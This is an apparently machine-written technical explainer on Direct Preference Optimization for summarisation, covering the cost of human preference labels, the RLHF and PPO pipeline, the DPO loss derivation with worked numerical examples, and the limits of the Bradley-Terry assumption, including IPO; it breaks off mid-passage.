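# Direct Preference Optimization for Summarisation When Human Labels Are Costly

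## Summaries, human comparisons and what they cost

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on human judgements about which of two outputs is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way of fitting language models to people's preferences. Their experiments included summarisation, which remains a common test for such methods. DPO needs much less computation than RLHF, but it does not by itself reduce the number of human judgements needed, and for some kinds of text those judgements are very expensive.

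### Why a summary has no single right answer

Two good summaries of the same text may share few words. One may be shorter while the other covers more, and the better choice depends on what the reader wants it for. In *How Much Annotation is Needed to Compare Summarization Models?*, Shaib, Barrow and colleagues (2024) hired people to rank three models' summaries of news articles by overall preference, then to rank the same summaries for a specific purpose. On one set of 100 articles, the annotators preferred the open model StableLM to GPT-4 only 21% of the time overall. When asked which summary best captured the main details of the event, they preferred StableLM 76% of the time.

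People also disagree when they are asked the same question. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives a hand-picked example. A Reddit user whose mother left when she was 14 is about to go shopping for wedding dresses, and fears breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law. One summary wrongly states that she is unsure whether to try dresses on, but mentions the trouble with her bridal party. The other is accurate but covers only her fear of crying and giving offence. Four labellers chose the first and three the second.

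Researchers long worked around the problem with ROUGE, an automatic score that measures the overlap between a summary and a reference summary written by a person. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) explains that its variants count shared words, shared word sequences or the longest common subsequence, and that scores range from 0 to 1. A faithful paraphrase in different words gets a low score. The recall version, which measures how much of the reference reappears in the summary, may not penalise overly long summaries.

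ROUGE is least reliable for comparing summaries from strong models, where reliable comparisons matter most for building good training data. Stiennon and colleagues checked how often the summary their labellers preferred also had the higher ROUGE score. The rate was about 57% for pairs from models trained only to imitate human summaries, and about 50%, no better than chance, for pairs from their best models. More recently, *LLM-ReSum* (2026) found weak or negative correlations with human judgement on most of the datasets it covers. Patents were an exception, because exact terminology matters in a patent summary.

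However, in 36 comparisons between systems, Shaib and colleagues found that ROUGE-1, the single-word version, picked the system people preferred 78% of the time, as often as GPT-4 did as an annotator. But picking the system that wins more often over a whole set of articles is easier than judging individual pairs of summaries, because errors on single articles can cancel out. Preference training needs a judgment on each pair, often between two summaries from the same model.

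The references are a problem too, because a summary that is better than its reference gets no credit for that when it is scored on closeness to the reference. On the CNN/Daily Mail news dataset, where the references are highlights from the news sites, Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers preferred the first three sentences of the article to the reference. Of 20 references they examined that had lost badly, 13 left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. For *References Matter* (2025), three graduate students in computational linguistics rated summaries without knowing their origin, and they typically scored those by language models above those by people.

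### The TL;DR dataset and its labellers

Reddit users often add a short summary to long posts, under the heading "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The original TL;DR dataset holds about 3 million such posts with their summaries. Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI cut it to 123,169 posts. They kept forums that a general reader could follow and summaries of 24 to 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), so that length would have less influence on judgements of quality. About two thirds of the remaining posts are about relationships. They also added 64,832 human comparisons, the kind of data that both RLHF and DPO train on. Each comparison consists of a post, two summaries and a judgement of which summary is better.

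An earlier OpenAI project had shown how labelling can go wrong. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) bought about 60,000 judgements from the labelling company Scale AI, each picking the best of four summaries. On TL;DR posts, the researchers agreed with the labellers 46% of the time. They agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and guessing would give 25%. The trained models mostly copied whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

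OpenAI therefore managed its labellers closely for the 2020 dataset. According to its blog post on the project, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, it hired about 80 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge. New labellers went through paid training and stayed only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. Before comparing two summaries, a labeller wrote down what each one seemed to mean without having seen the post, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have hidden. The labeller then chose between them on a nine-point scale of confidence. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's tasks came from a shared pool, so that the researchers could measure agreement. The researchers also answered questions in a chat room, held video calls and dismissed the weakest performers.

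After all this, two labellers who saw the same pair agreed 72% of the time, where chance is 50%. On a subset that the researchers also judged, labellers matched researchers 77% of the time. Researchers matched one another 73% of the time, and reached about 95% only after discussing the cases together. So most of the disagreement does not come from carelessness. Agreement is similar beyond Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's later work on general instructions, reports 73% agreement among the labellers who produced its training data and 77% among a separate group.

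Taking a majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. OpenAI still paid for just one label for most pairs, because it preferred having more pairs to having cleaner labels. When it tried discarding doubtful labels, the trained model generally became less accurate.

### What a comparison costs

OpenAI paid labellers by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they finished, and did not publish the rate. Stiennon and colleagues say only that the training set took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means between 2,000 and 6,000 hours, each comparison took roughly two to five and a half minutes.

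Prices from other projects give a partial estimate of the cost. *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment* (2024) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $0.25 for each choice between two summaries of a post. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates $0.67 for a TL;DR comparison, based on Google Cloud's price of about $0.11 per 50 words and an average of 304 words to read. At those two prices, OpenAI's 64,832 comparisons would cost about $16,000 and $43,000. Neither figure includes the training and supervision that made the labels usable. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives a similar range for preference pairs in general, $0.10 to $0.70 a pair for between ten seconds and five minutes of work.

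Labellers spend much of their time reading the source. OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) spreads that reading time over several labels by having a labeller read a passage once and then compare up to three pairs drawn from three summaries of it. These labels are correlated, so three of them carry less information than three labels on separate texts. Labelling time rises quickly with longer material. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), simply choosing between two long answers to a deliberately hard question took 419 seconds on average, or about seven minutes.

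### How RLHF uses the comparisons

RLHF starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pretrained language model learns to imitate example summaries. Reddit users had already written the examples for TL;DR, so OpenAI needed no labelling for this stage. Where no such examples exist, somebody has to write them. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, which is the argument for collecting comparisons next. The SFT model, sometimes along with other models, generates several summaries of each post, and labellers choose between them.

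The next step turns these choices into a number. A reward model is a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single score, r(x, y), for a summary y of a post x. To connect scores with choices, RLHF usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. The probability that a labeller prefers summary A to summary B is

P(A preferred to B | x) = exp(r(x, A)) / (exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

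where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points 88%. Only the difference matters: adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over the labelled pairs.

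This stage uses the labels already bought and needs only modest computation. It also shows how slowly accuracy improves with more labels. When Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy on unseen pairs. The last doubling required about 32,000 more human judgements.

In the final stage the language model, now called the policy, writes summaries of posts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, usually Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring summaries more probable. No person is involved unless the developers decide to collect fresh labels along the way. The quantity that PPO maximises is the score minus a penalty:

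R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here π(y | x) is the probability of the summary under the policy, and π_ref(y | x) is its probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own summaries is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The setting β (beta) controls how strongly that movement is penalised.

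The penalty keeps the policy from settling on a single kind of output. It also keeps the policy's summaries close to those the reward model trained on, because its scores are a poor guide to quality for summaries that are very different. Stiennon and colleagues tested this by gradually weakening the penalty. Labellers liked the summaries more at first and then less, until higher scores went with summaries that people liked less. OpenAI gives an example of an overoptimised summary, which begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

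A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with a suitable penalty wrote summaries that labellers preferred to those written by the Reddit posters 61% of the time. A model ten times larger, trained only with supervised learning, had a win rate of 43%. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy reached about 70%. Correcting for length lowered this to 65%, because labellers tended to favour longer summaries and the policy had learned to write them.

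### Three kinds of expense

PPO took about 320 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for one day) and a million practice summaries for the larger policy. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) openly rebuilt the TL;DR pipeline in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. PPO typically needs three or four models in GPU memory at once, and the policy must keep generating text throughout training. They list more than 20 implementation details, some as small as which token marks the end of a summary. A wrong choice of that token can produce a model that does not stop writing. They trained their reward model on 92,858 pairs, the training portion of the public release, compared with 64,832 in the original paper.

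| Stage | Human work | Computing | Engineering | With DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Example summaries, free for TL;DR | One pass over 116,722 examples | Routine | Stays |
| Collecting pairs | One judgement per pair, thousands of hours in all | Generating the candidates | Labelling website, instructions, checks on agreement | Stays |
| Reward model | None beyond the pairs | One pass over the pairs | Moderate | Goes |
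| PPO | None, unless fresh labels are collected | About 320 GPU-days for 6.7 billion parameters | Heavy | Goes |

DPO replaces the last two rows with a single round of training on the labelled pairs, using a classification loss. This saves computing and engineering work, but the second row stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues' recipe begins by generating two outputs for each prompt and having people label them, though they add that in practice one would rather reuse a public dataset. For Reddit posts, that makes the labels free, because OpenAI has already paid for them. A hospital that wants summaries of its own records has no such dataset.

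### Why expert judgements cost more

Almost anyone can judge a summary of a Reddit post, but judging a summary of a patient's history takes someone who would notice a missing drug allergy, and such people charge more and take longer. US physicians received $200 an hour and physicians elsewhere $125 for work on *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of AI advice on how urgently patients need care. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (2025), Croxford, Gao and colleagues report that clinicians took about ten minutes to assess one summary of a patient's earlier visits. At these rates, a judgement costs $21 to $33, between 30 and 130 times the crowd prices for Reddit posts. A dataset as large as OpenAI's would take 10,800 hours of physicians' time and cost between $1.4 million and $2.2 million. This estimate is rough, since Croxford's clinicians graded single summaries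 on nine qualities, and choosing between two summaries might be faster.

*Decide less, communicate more* (2025) used cheaper experts, hiring five medical experts through Upwork at $22 to $35 an hour to check health claims. Each claim took about 20 minutes and so cost $7 to $12, and finding the experts took four weeks and a review of 117 proposals. For *Summarizing, Simplifying, and Synthesizing Medical Evidence Using GPT-3 (with Varying Success)* (2023), three Upwork specialists assessed 150 summaries of medical research each, for a little over $3,700 in total, or about $8 a sample. Because of the price, the researchers hired fewer annotators than they would have on a general crowdwork site. The specialists still disagreed, with an average kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. ROUGE is not a good substitute for expert assessment, since Croxford and colleagues had found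 in earlier work that it tracks human evaluations of medical text poorly.

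## How the DPO loss replaces the reward model and reinforcement learning

RLHF uses reinforcement learning to search for the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty. In theory, an exact formula gives this policy for any reward function. Rafailov and colleagues took the formula from earlier work and rearranged it to give, for any policy, a reward function for which that policy is best. One can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, as if it were the reward model.

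### From the RLHF objective to a loss on pairs

For a single post x, PPO tries to maximise the average, over the summaries y that the policy writes, of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Dividing by −β turns this into a quantity to minimise, the average of

log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) − r(x, y)/β = log( π(y | x) / [π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)] ).

This is almost a KL divergence, which is the average log ratio of one distribution to another. The obstacle is that the terms in square brackets do not form a distribution, because over all possible summaries they do not add up to 1. Their sum is

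Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

and dividing by it gives a proper distribution:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence of π from π_opt, minus log Z(x). The policy does not affect log Z(x), which depends only on the post, the reward and the reference model. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π_opt. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each summary by exp(r/β) and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

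Nobody can compute this policy directly for a language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible summary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10^112 sequences of 24 tokens, the length of the shortest summaries in the TL;DR dataset. PPO avoids the sum by sampling summaries and making the high-scoring ones more probable. DPO avoids it by solving the formula for the reward. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

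r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The impossible sum is still there, but it has the same value for every summary of the same post. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so the sum cancels:

P(y_1 preferred to y_2 | x) = σ( β log(π_opt(y_1 | x) / π_ref(y_1 | x)) − β log(π_opt(y_2 | x) / π_ref(y_2 | x)) ).

This equation links human choices to a policy without mentioning a reward. To get a training loss, DPO puts the policy being trained, π, in the place of π_opt and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. With y_w for the preferred summary (the winner) and y_l for the other, the loss on one labelled pair is

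L = −log σ( β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) ),

and training minimises its average over the dataset. This is the loss RLHF uses for its reward model, with one substitution. A separate network's score gives way to the implicit reward, β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which comes from the policy and the reference model. That explains the subtitle of the DPO paper, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model".

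Rafailov and colleagues prove that implicit rewards can express the same preferences as a separate reward model, as long as β is positive and the reference model gives every summary some probability. Adding the same constant to the scores of all summaries of a post changes neither the predicted choices nor the best policy, so rewards that differ only in this way are interchangeable. Each such group of rewards has exactly one member of the implicit form. Because the constant can vary between posts, implicit rewards can rank summaries of the same post, but a score of 0.5 on one post and 0.3 on another does not show which summary is better.

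Z(x) also cancels when labellers rank several summaries of a post. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices: the best of the whole set, then the best of what remains, and so on. Each choice is among summaries of the same post, so they all share the same Z(x). With two summaries, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

### A check on two summaries

Suppose a post has only two possible summaries, A and B. The reference model writes A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time. A has a reward of 0, B has a reward of 1, and β is 0.5.

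| | Summary A | Summary B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probability | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Reward r | 0 | 1 | |
| exp(r/β) | 1 | 7.39 | |
| Reference probability × exp(r/β) | 0.80 | 1.48 | Z = 2.28 |
| Optimal policy | 0.35 | 0.65 | 1 |
| β log(optimal / reference) | −0.41 | 0.59 | |

The last row shows the rewards recovered from the two sets of probabilities. They differ by exactly 1, as the original rewards of 0 and 1 do, but both are too low by the missing constant, β log Z = 0.41.

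The 35:65 split also has a higher net value than either extreme. A policy that always wrote B would have a reward of 1 and a KL penalty of 0.80, for a net value of about 0.2. Keeping the reference model would also give a net value of 0.2, with no penalty. The optimal policy has an average reward of 0.65 and a penalty of 0.24, for a net value of 0.41.

The result depends heavily on β. When β is 0.1, the optimal policy writes B more than 99.9% of the time, but when β is 1 it writes B only about 40% of the time, so the worse summary remains more common. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that the implicit reward measures how far the policy has shifted from the reference model. A higher implicit reward for B therefore means that B's probability has risen relative to A's, but B may still be less probable.

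### One training step

In practice, training moves the policy closer to the optimum through many small updates. To score a summary, the policy takes the post and the finished summary as input and assigns a probability to each summary token given everything before it. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the summary. The reference model scores the summary in the same way.

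At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero. The predicted probability that the labeller prefers the chosen summary is therefore 50%, and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69.

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that, partway through training, the policy's log-probability is 2 higher than the reference model's for the preferred summary and 3 lower for the other. The policy is then about seven times as likely as the reference model to produce the preferred summary, and about a twentieth as likely to produce the other. Over a 30-token summary, though, a rise of 2 makes each token only about 7% more probable on average. The implicit rewards are 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and 0.1 × (−3) = −0.3, so the margin between them is 0.5. The predicted probability of the labeller's choice is σ(0.5), or 62%, and the loss is −log 0.62, or 0.47.

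The gradient determines what happens next. Writing m for the margin, the slope of −log σ(m) is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so m changes only through the policy's two log-probabilities, and the gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β σ(−m) [ ∇log π(y_w | x) − ∇log π(y_l | x) ].

Training moves against the gradient, so the bracket pushes the preferred summary's log-probability up and the other's down. The weight σ(−m) scales this push. It equals the probability that the model currently assigns to the rejected summary being preferred. In the example it has fallen from 0.5 at the start to 0.38, so the pair now has about three quarters of its original weight.

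| State of the pair (β = 0.1) | Change in log-probability, preferred / other | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 / 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Partly learned | +2 / −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Learned the wrong way round | −3 / +2 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| Thoroughly learned | +20 / −30 | 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Pairs that the model gets wrong have the most influence, and pairs that it has thoroughly learned have almost none. (Readers who check the derivation in the appendix of the DPO paper will find the two summaries swapped inside the weight, which would give the opposite behaviour. The formula in the paper's main text is the correct one.)

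The weight is also the only place where the reference model enters the gradient. Without it, every pair would count equally throughout training, and since a log-probability has no lower limit, training could keep driving down those of the rejected summaries. Rafailov and colleagues tried an unweighted method called unlikelihood training, which raises the log-probability of preferred summaries and lowers that of rejected ones. The resulting model was useless on TL;DR. Its summary of one post about a relationship began with "girl" and then repeated "when" dozens of times.

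A larger β makes the weight shrink sooner, which keeps the policy closer to the reference model. If people prefer one summary to another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of one point, the loss is lowest when the two log ratios differ by 1/β. With β at 0.5, the difference is 2, and the odds of the better summary against the worse one are 7.4 times what they were under the reference model, as in the two-summary example. With β at 0.1, the difference is 10 and the factor is about 22,000. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for TL;DR, with little tuning.

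According to Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, the choice of β and the dataset together fix how far DPO's ideal policy is from the reference model. PPO instead samples new summaries during training, and some PPO runs also adjust the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

### The procedure

1. Fine-tune a pretrained language model on example summaries to get the SFT model.
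2. Sample two summaries of each post from the SFT model and have a person choose the better one, or take an existing set of labelled pairs.
3. Make two copies of the SFT model. Freeze one as the reference model and train the other as the policy. If the pairs came from a model that is no longer available, first fine-tune a model on the preferred summaries and use that as the reference.
4. Compute the reference model's log-probability for both summaries in every pair, and store the results.
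5. Take a batch of pairs, compute the policy's log-probabilities for the same summaries, and work out the margins and the loss.
6. Update the policy by the gradient and return to step 5 with the next batch.

The substitute reference model in step 3 matters because DPO's procedure assumes that the reference model generated the summary pairs. Fine-tuning the substitute on the preferred summaries brings it closer to the unavailable model that generated them, though it cannot recreate that model.

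The loss takes four lines of Python in Lambert's version. Rafailov and colleagues used batches of 64 pairs and a very low learning rate of one millionth, which they reached gradually over the first 150 steps. According to Lambert, researchers took some months after the paper appeared to find the data and settings that made DPO work well, including surprisingly low learning rates.

### What stays in memory and what is never sampled

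PPO has to generate and score new summaries at every step, and a run typically takes hundreds of steps, according to *OPPO* (2025), a proposal for speeding PPO up. PPO uses at least four models, listed in *Efficient RLHF* (2023): the policy, the reference model, the reward model and a value model. The value model estimates the expected score, which PPO compares with the score a summary actually gets.

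| Model | In PPO | In DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | In training; writes new summaries at every step | In training; writes nothing |
| Reference model | Frozen; needed for every new summary | Frozen; can finish its work before training starts |
| Reward model | Frozen; scores every new summary | None |
| Value model | In training alongside the policy | None |

DPO never samples from the policy during training, whereas OpenAI's larger PPO policy generated a million summaries in training. The dataset already contains every text DPO needs, and the policy only has to assign probabilities to those texts. This is much faster than generating summaries, because a model can process all the tokens of a finished summary at once but must produce new ones one at a time.

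Because the training texts are fixed, the reference model can also be removed from memory. Its log-probabilities for them never change, so step 4 needs to run only once. For the 92,858 training pairs in the public TL;DR release, this means storing 185,716 numbers. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by half compared with keeping both models loaded. That estimate is probably too high when training updates all of the policy's weights, because a model in training also needs memory for gradients and optimiser state, while a frozen model needs little more than its weights. PPO needs that extra training memory for both the policy and the value model.

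DPO needs neither a value model nor Z(x) because it always compares two summaries of the same post, and subtracting the same amount from both scores doesn't change the comparison. PPO learns erratically unless it subtracts the expected score for each post, since almost any summary of an easy post may score well. Rafailov and colleagues show that β log Z(x) can serve as this expected score. Earlier projects had approximated it with a learned value model, which can be hard to train, or with the score of a single human-written summary.

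In the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*, Xiao and Zhu (2026) call DPO generally more "sample-efficient" than PPO. The samples here are the texts that PPO generates during training, which DPO does not need; the term does not mean that DPO needs fewer human labels. In one respect PPO gets more out of the same labels, because once it has a reward model it can train on posts that nobody has labelled, as it did in Rafailov and colleagues' TL;DR experiment, whereas DPO learns only from posts with a labelled pair. Xiao and Zhu also point out that PPO can explore and find good outputs that are not in any dataset.

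Developers still use DPO because of its low cost. In *Lecture 6* of a course that accompanies the book, Lambert names Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, among the models trained with it. Lambert thinks that DPO produces a good model but not the best one, and that most large labs have the engineering resources to get more out of other methods.

### When DPO and RLHF reach the same policy

Under ideal conditions the choice between the two methods would affect only the cost. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that both then reach the highest possible value of the RLHF objective, measured with the true reward. The result needs all of the following:

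- People's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for some true reward.
- There is unlimited preference data on pairs drawn from the reference model.
- Training finds the exact optimum at every stage.
- The reward model is able to represent the true reward, and the policy is able to represent the optimal policy for it.

With unlimited data, the best reward model reproduces the true reward up to a constant for each post, and that constant doesn't affect the policy RLHF then finds. The DPO loss is lowest when the predicted preference probability for every pair of summaries equals the true one. This determines the policy's odds between any two summaries and, because its probabilities must add up to 1, the whole policy.

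*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) contains a similar theorem for a dataset that records the true preference probabilities. If p is the share of people who prefer y_w to y_l, the policy that both methods reach satisfies

π_opt(y_w | x) / π_opt(y_l | x) = [π_ref(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] × [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β).

In the two-summary example, a reward gap of 1 means that 73% of people prefer B, or odds of 2.72 to 1. Raising these odds to the power 1/β, which is 2 when β is 0.5, gives 7.39. Multiplying by the reference odds of 0.25 gives 1.85, or a probability of 0.65 for B. This matches the earlier answer, but the calculation uses the preference odds instead of the reward.

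The Bradley-Terry condition requires more than a consistent ranking of summaries. Wills and colleagues give an exact test using the log-odds of each preference, log(p / (1 − p)). For any three summaries, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, then 88% must prefer A to C. A figure of 80% would violate the condition, even though A would still rank first and C last. A larger network would not help, because giving each summary a single score cannot reproduce those three percentages. The reward model in RLHF has the same limit because it uses the same formula.

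Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that equivalence also requires RLHF's optimal policy to make the preferred summary more probable than the other. The two-summary example with β at 1 violates this condition, since the optimal policy still writes A about 60% of the time. But the cancellation of Z(x) does not depend on the condition, and exact RLHF would give the same 60%. Their objection is better understood as a criticism of the objective that both methods share. When β is large, that objective can preserve the reference model's tendency to favour worse summaries.

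Rafailov and colleagues tested how well each method optimises that objective in a case where they knew the true reward. The task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and an existing sentiment classifier supplied the reward. They took 25,000 review openings, sampled four continuations of each from the SFT model, and used the classifier to label all six possible pairs, which gave 150,000 labelled pairs without human work. Across 22 training runs with different settings and methods, DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL divergence. It also beat PPO runs that used the classifier as their reward.

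The theorem does not predict this lead, because the two methods would perform equally well with perfect training. DPO probably did better because PPO fell further short of the optimum. The test also suited DPO unusually well, since pairs were plentiful, labels were consistent and the continuations came from the reference model itself. Human labels for summaries are scarcer and noisier, although DPO also did at least as well as PPO in the paper's TL;DR experiment. Shi and colleagues show that when the ideal conditions do not hold, RLHF has the advantage if the policy is too limited to represent the optimum, and DPO has the advantage if the reward model is too limited.

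## What DPO assumes about the preference data

DPO depends on the quality of its labelled pairs and makes four assumptions about them. A single score per summary must explain people's choices, and their disagreements must follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The pairs should also resemble what the reference model would write and cover the kinds of summary that the policy might move towards. Real datasets fall short on all four assumptions, with different consequences for each.

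### One score for each summary

Suppose summary A of a post is the shortest, B is the most complete and C is the easiest to read. A third of readers rank them A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Every reader is consistent, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. One reader who judges some pairs on brevity and others on coverage can produce the same cycle.

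DPO still finds a compromise, but it depends on which pairs the developers happened to label. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores are equal and the policy keeps the reference model's odds, so three clear majority preferences have no effect. If nobody compares A with C, the scores that fit the other two pairs imply that 80% of readers prefer A to C, when only a third do.

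Disagreement among readers matters even when their preferences don't form a cycle. Suppose that 70% of readers want a short summary and 30% a full one, and that the reference model writes each kind half the time. DPO's ideal policy writes the short one 84% of the time when β is 0.5, and more than 99.9% of the time when β is 0.1. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes this tilt towards the majority and several methods that try to correct it. One of them, MinMax-DPO, minimises the regret of the worst-served group of readers. A simpler option for summarisation is to state the reader's purpose in the prompt and have labellers judge with that purpose in mind. Summaries for busy readers and for specialists then belong to different prompts, each with its own scores.

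Going back to RLHF does not solve the problem. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that DPO and RLHF share the same optimal policy even when preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry, provided the best-fitting scores are finite.

They also tried DPO on four options, three of which form a cycle while the fourth beats each of the others 75% of the time. DPO picked one of the three, which they attribute to that option's 99% win rate against one other option. The loss alone does not explain that choice, because when every pair is equally common, Bradley-Terry scores rank options by overall win rate, which puts the fourth option first. The result probably reflects how they sampled the pairs or trained the policy.

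### Noise of the right kind

Bradley-Terry allows for labels that go against the better summary, but only at a rate that falls as the gap in scores grows.

Suppose that 80% of readers prefer summary A to summary B. With many labels on this pair, the average DPO loss at a margin of m in favour of A is

−0.8 log σ(m) − 0.2 log σ(−m).

If 80% of readers prefer summary A, the slope of the average DPO loss with respect to the margin m is σ(m) − 0.8. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(m) = 0.8, which gives m = log 4, or about 1.39. More generally, if a share p of readers prefers A, the loss is lowest at m = log(p / (1 − p)).

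Most pairs in the TL;DR dataset, however, have only one label. If that labeller chose A, the recorded preference for A is 100%, so the second term disappears and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows.

| Margin for A | Predicted share preferring A | Average loss, many labels (80% for A) | Loss, one label (for A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1.39 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.65 | 0.05 |
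| 5 | 99.3% | 1.01 | 0.007 |

When a pair's only label favours summary A over summary B, a larger margin always lowers the DPO loss, whatever the value of β. The margin is β times the change in the log-odds of A against B, so raising β only reduces the change needed to reach a given margin. In the limit the policy never writes B, even though a fifth of readers prefer it. One time in five the only label favours B instead, and training pushes the policy towards never writing A. Buying three labels per pair would triple the cost, and all three would still agree 52% of the time.

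A reward model trained on single labels has the same problem in theory, since its ideal scores are also infinite. Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less affected in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores moderate enough for the KL penalty to keep the policy close to the reference model. DPO does not train a separate reward model, so it lacks this regularisation.

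An experiment with three options and one label per pair showed an extreme case of overfitting. A beat B and C, and B beat C. After 18,000 training steps, DPO chose A almost every time, however strong the regularisation. Language models train for far fewer steps per label, often in a single pass over the data, and they share weights across posts, so they cannot easily fit each label separately. Overfitting is still a risk when the dataset is small and training makes several passes over it.

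### Losses with a finite target

To remove the incentive for ever-larger margins, Azar and colleagues proposed Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO). Let h be the change in the log-odds of the preferred summary against the other, relative to the reference model:

h = log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)).

The DPO loss is −log σ(βh). The IPO loss is

L_IPO = (h − 1/(2β))²,

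with β in place of the paper's τ. This loss is zero at h = 1/(2β) and rises on either side, so training pulls the policy back if it overshoots. In DPO's units, where the margin is βh, the target is always 0.5. Even with one label per pair, β now controls how far the policy moves. At the target, the odds of the preferred summary are 2.7 times the reference model's when β is 0.5, and 148 times when β is 0.1.

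IPO also averages conflicting labels. If 80% of many labels favour A, the best margin is 0.3. With a single label, the target is +0.5 80% of the time and −0.5 20% of the time, which also averages 0.3. Individual labels are still noisy, but they no longer push the model towards certainty.

IPO's squared loss comes from a different objective. Under Bradley-Terry, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise the log-odds that the policy's summary beats one from the pool that supplied the pairs, minus the KL penalty. Raising the probability of winning from 98% to 99% then counts for more than raising it from 50% to 60%. IPO replaces the log-odds with the probability itself, so the rise from 50% to 60% counts ten times as much as the rise from 98% to 99%. This objective does not assume Bradley-Terry.

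However, a fixed target can leave the policy more likely to write the rejected summary than the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* shows that IPO adds the target to the reference model's existing log-odds between the two summaries. Suppose the reference model is 100 times as likely to write the rejected summary as the preferred one. With β at 0.5, a policy that meets the IPO target exactly is still 37 times as likely to write the rejected summary. With β at 0.1, it is slightly more likely to write the preferred one.

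SLiC-HF, which appeared in the same month as DPO, also stops at a finite margin, but it measures the margin differently. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, use the loss

L = max(0, δ − log π(y_w | x) + log π(y_l | x)) − λ log π(y_target | x).

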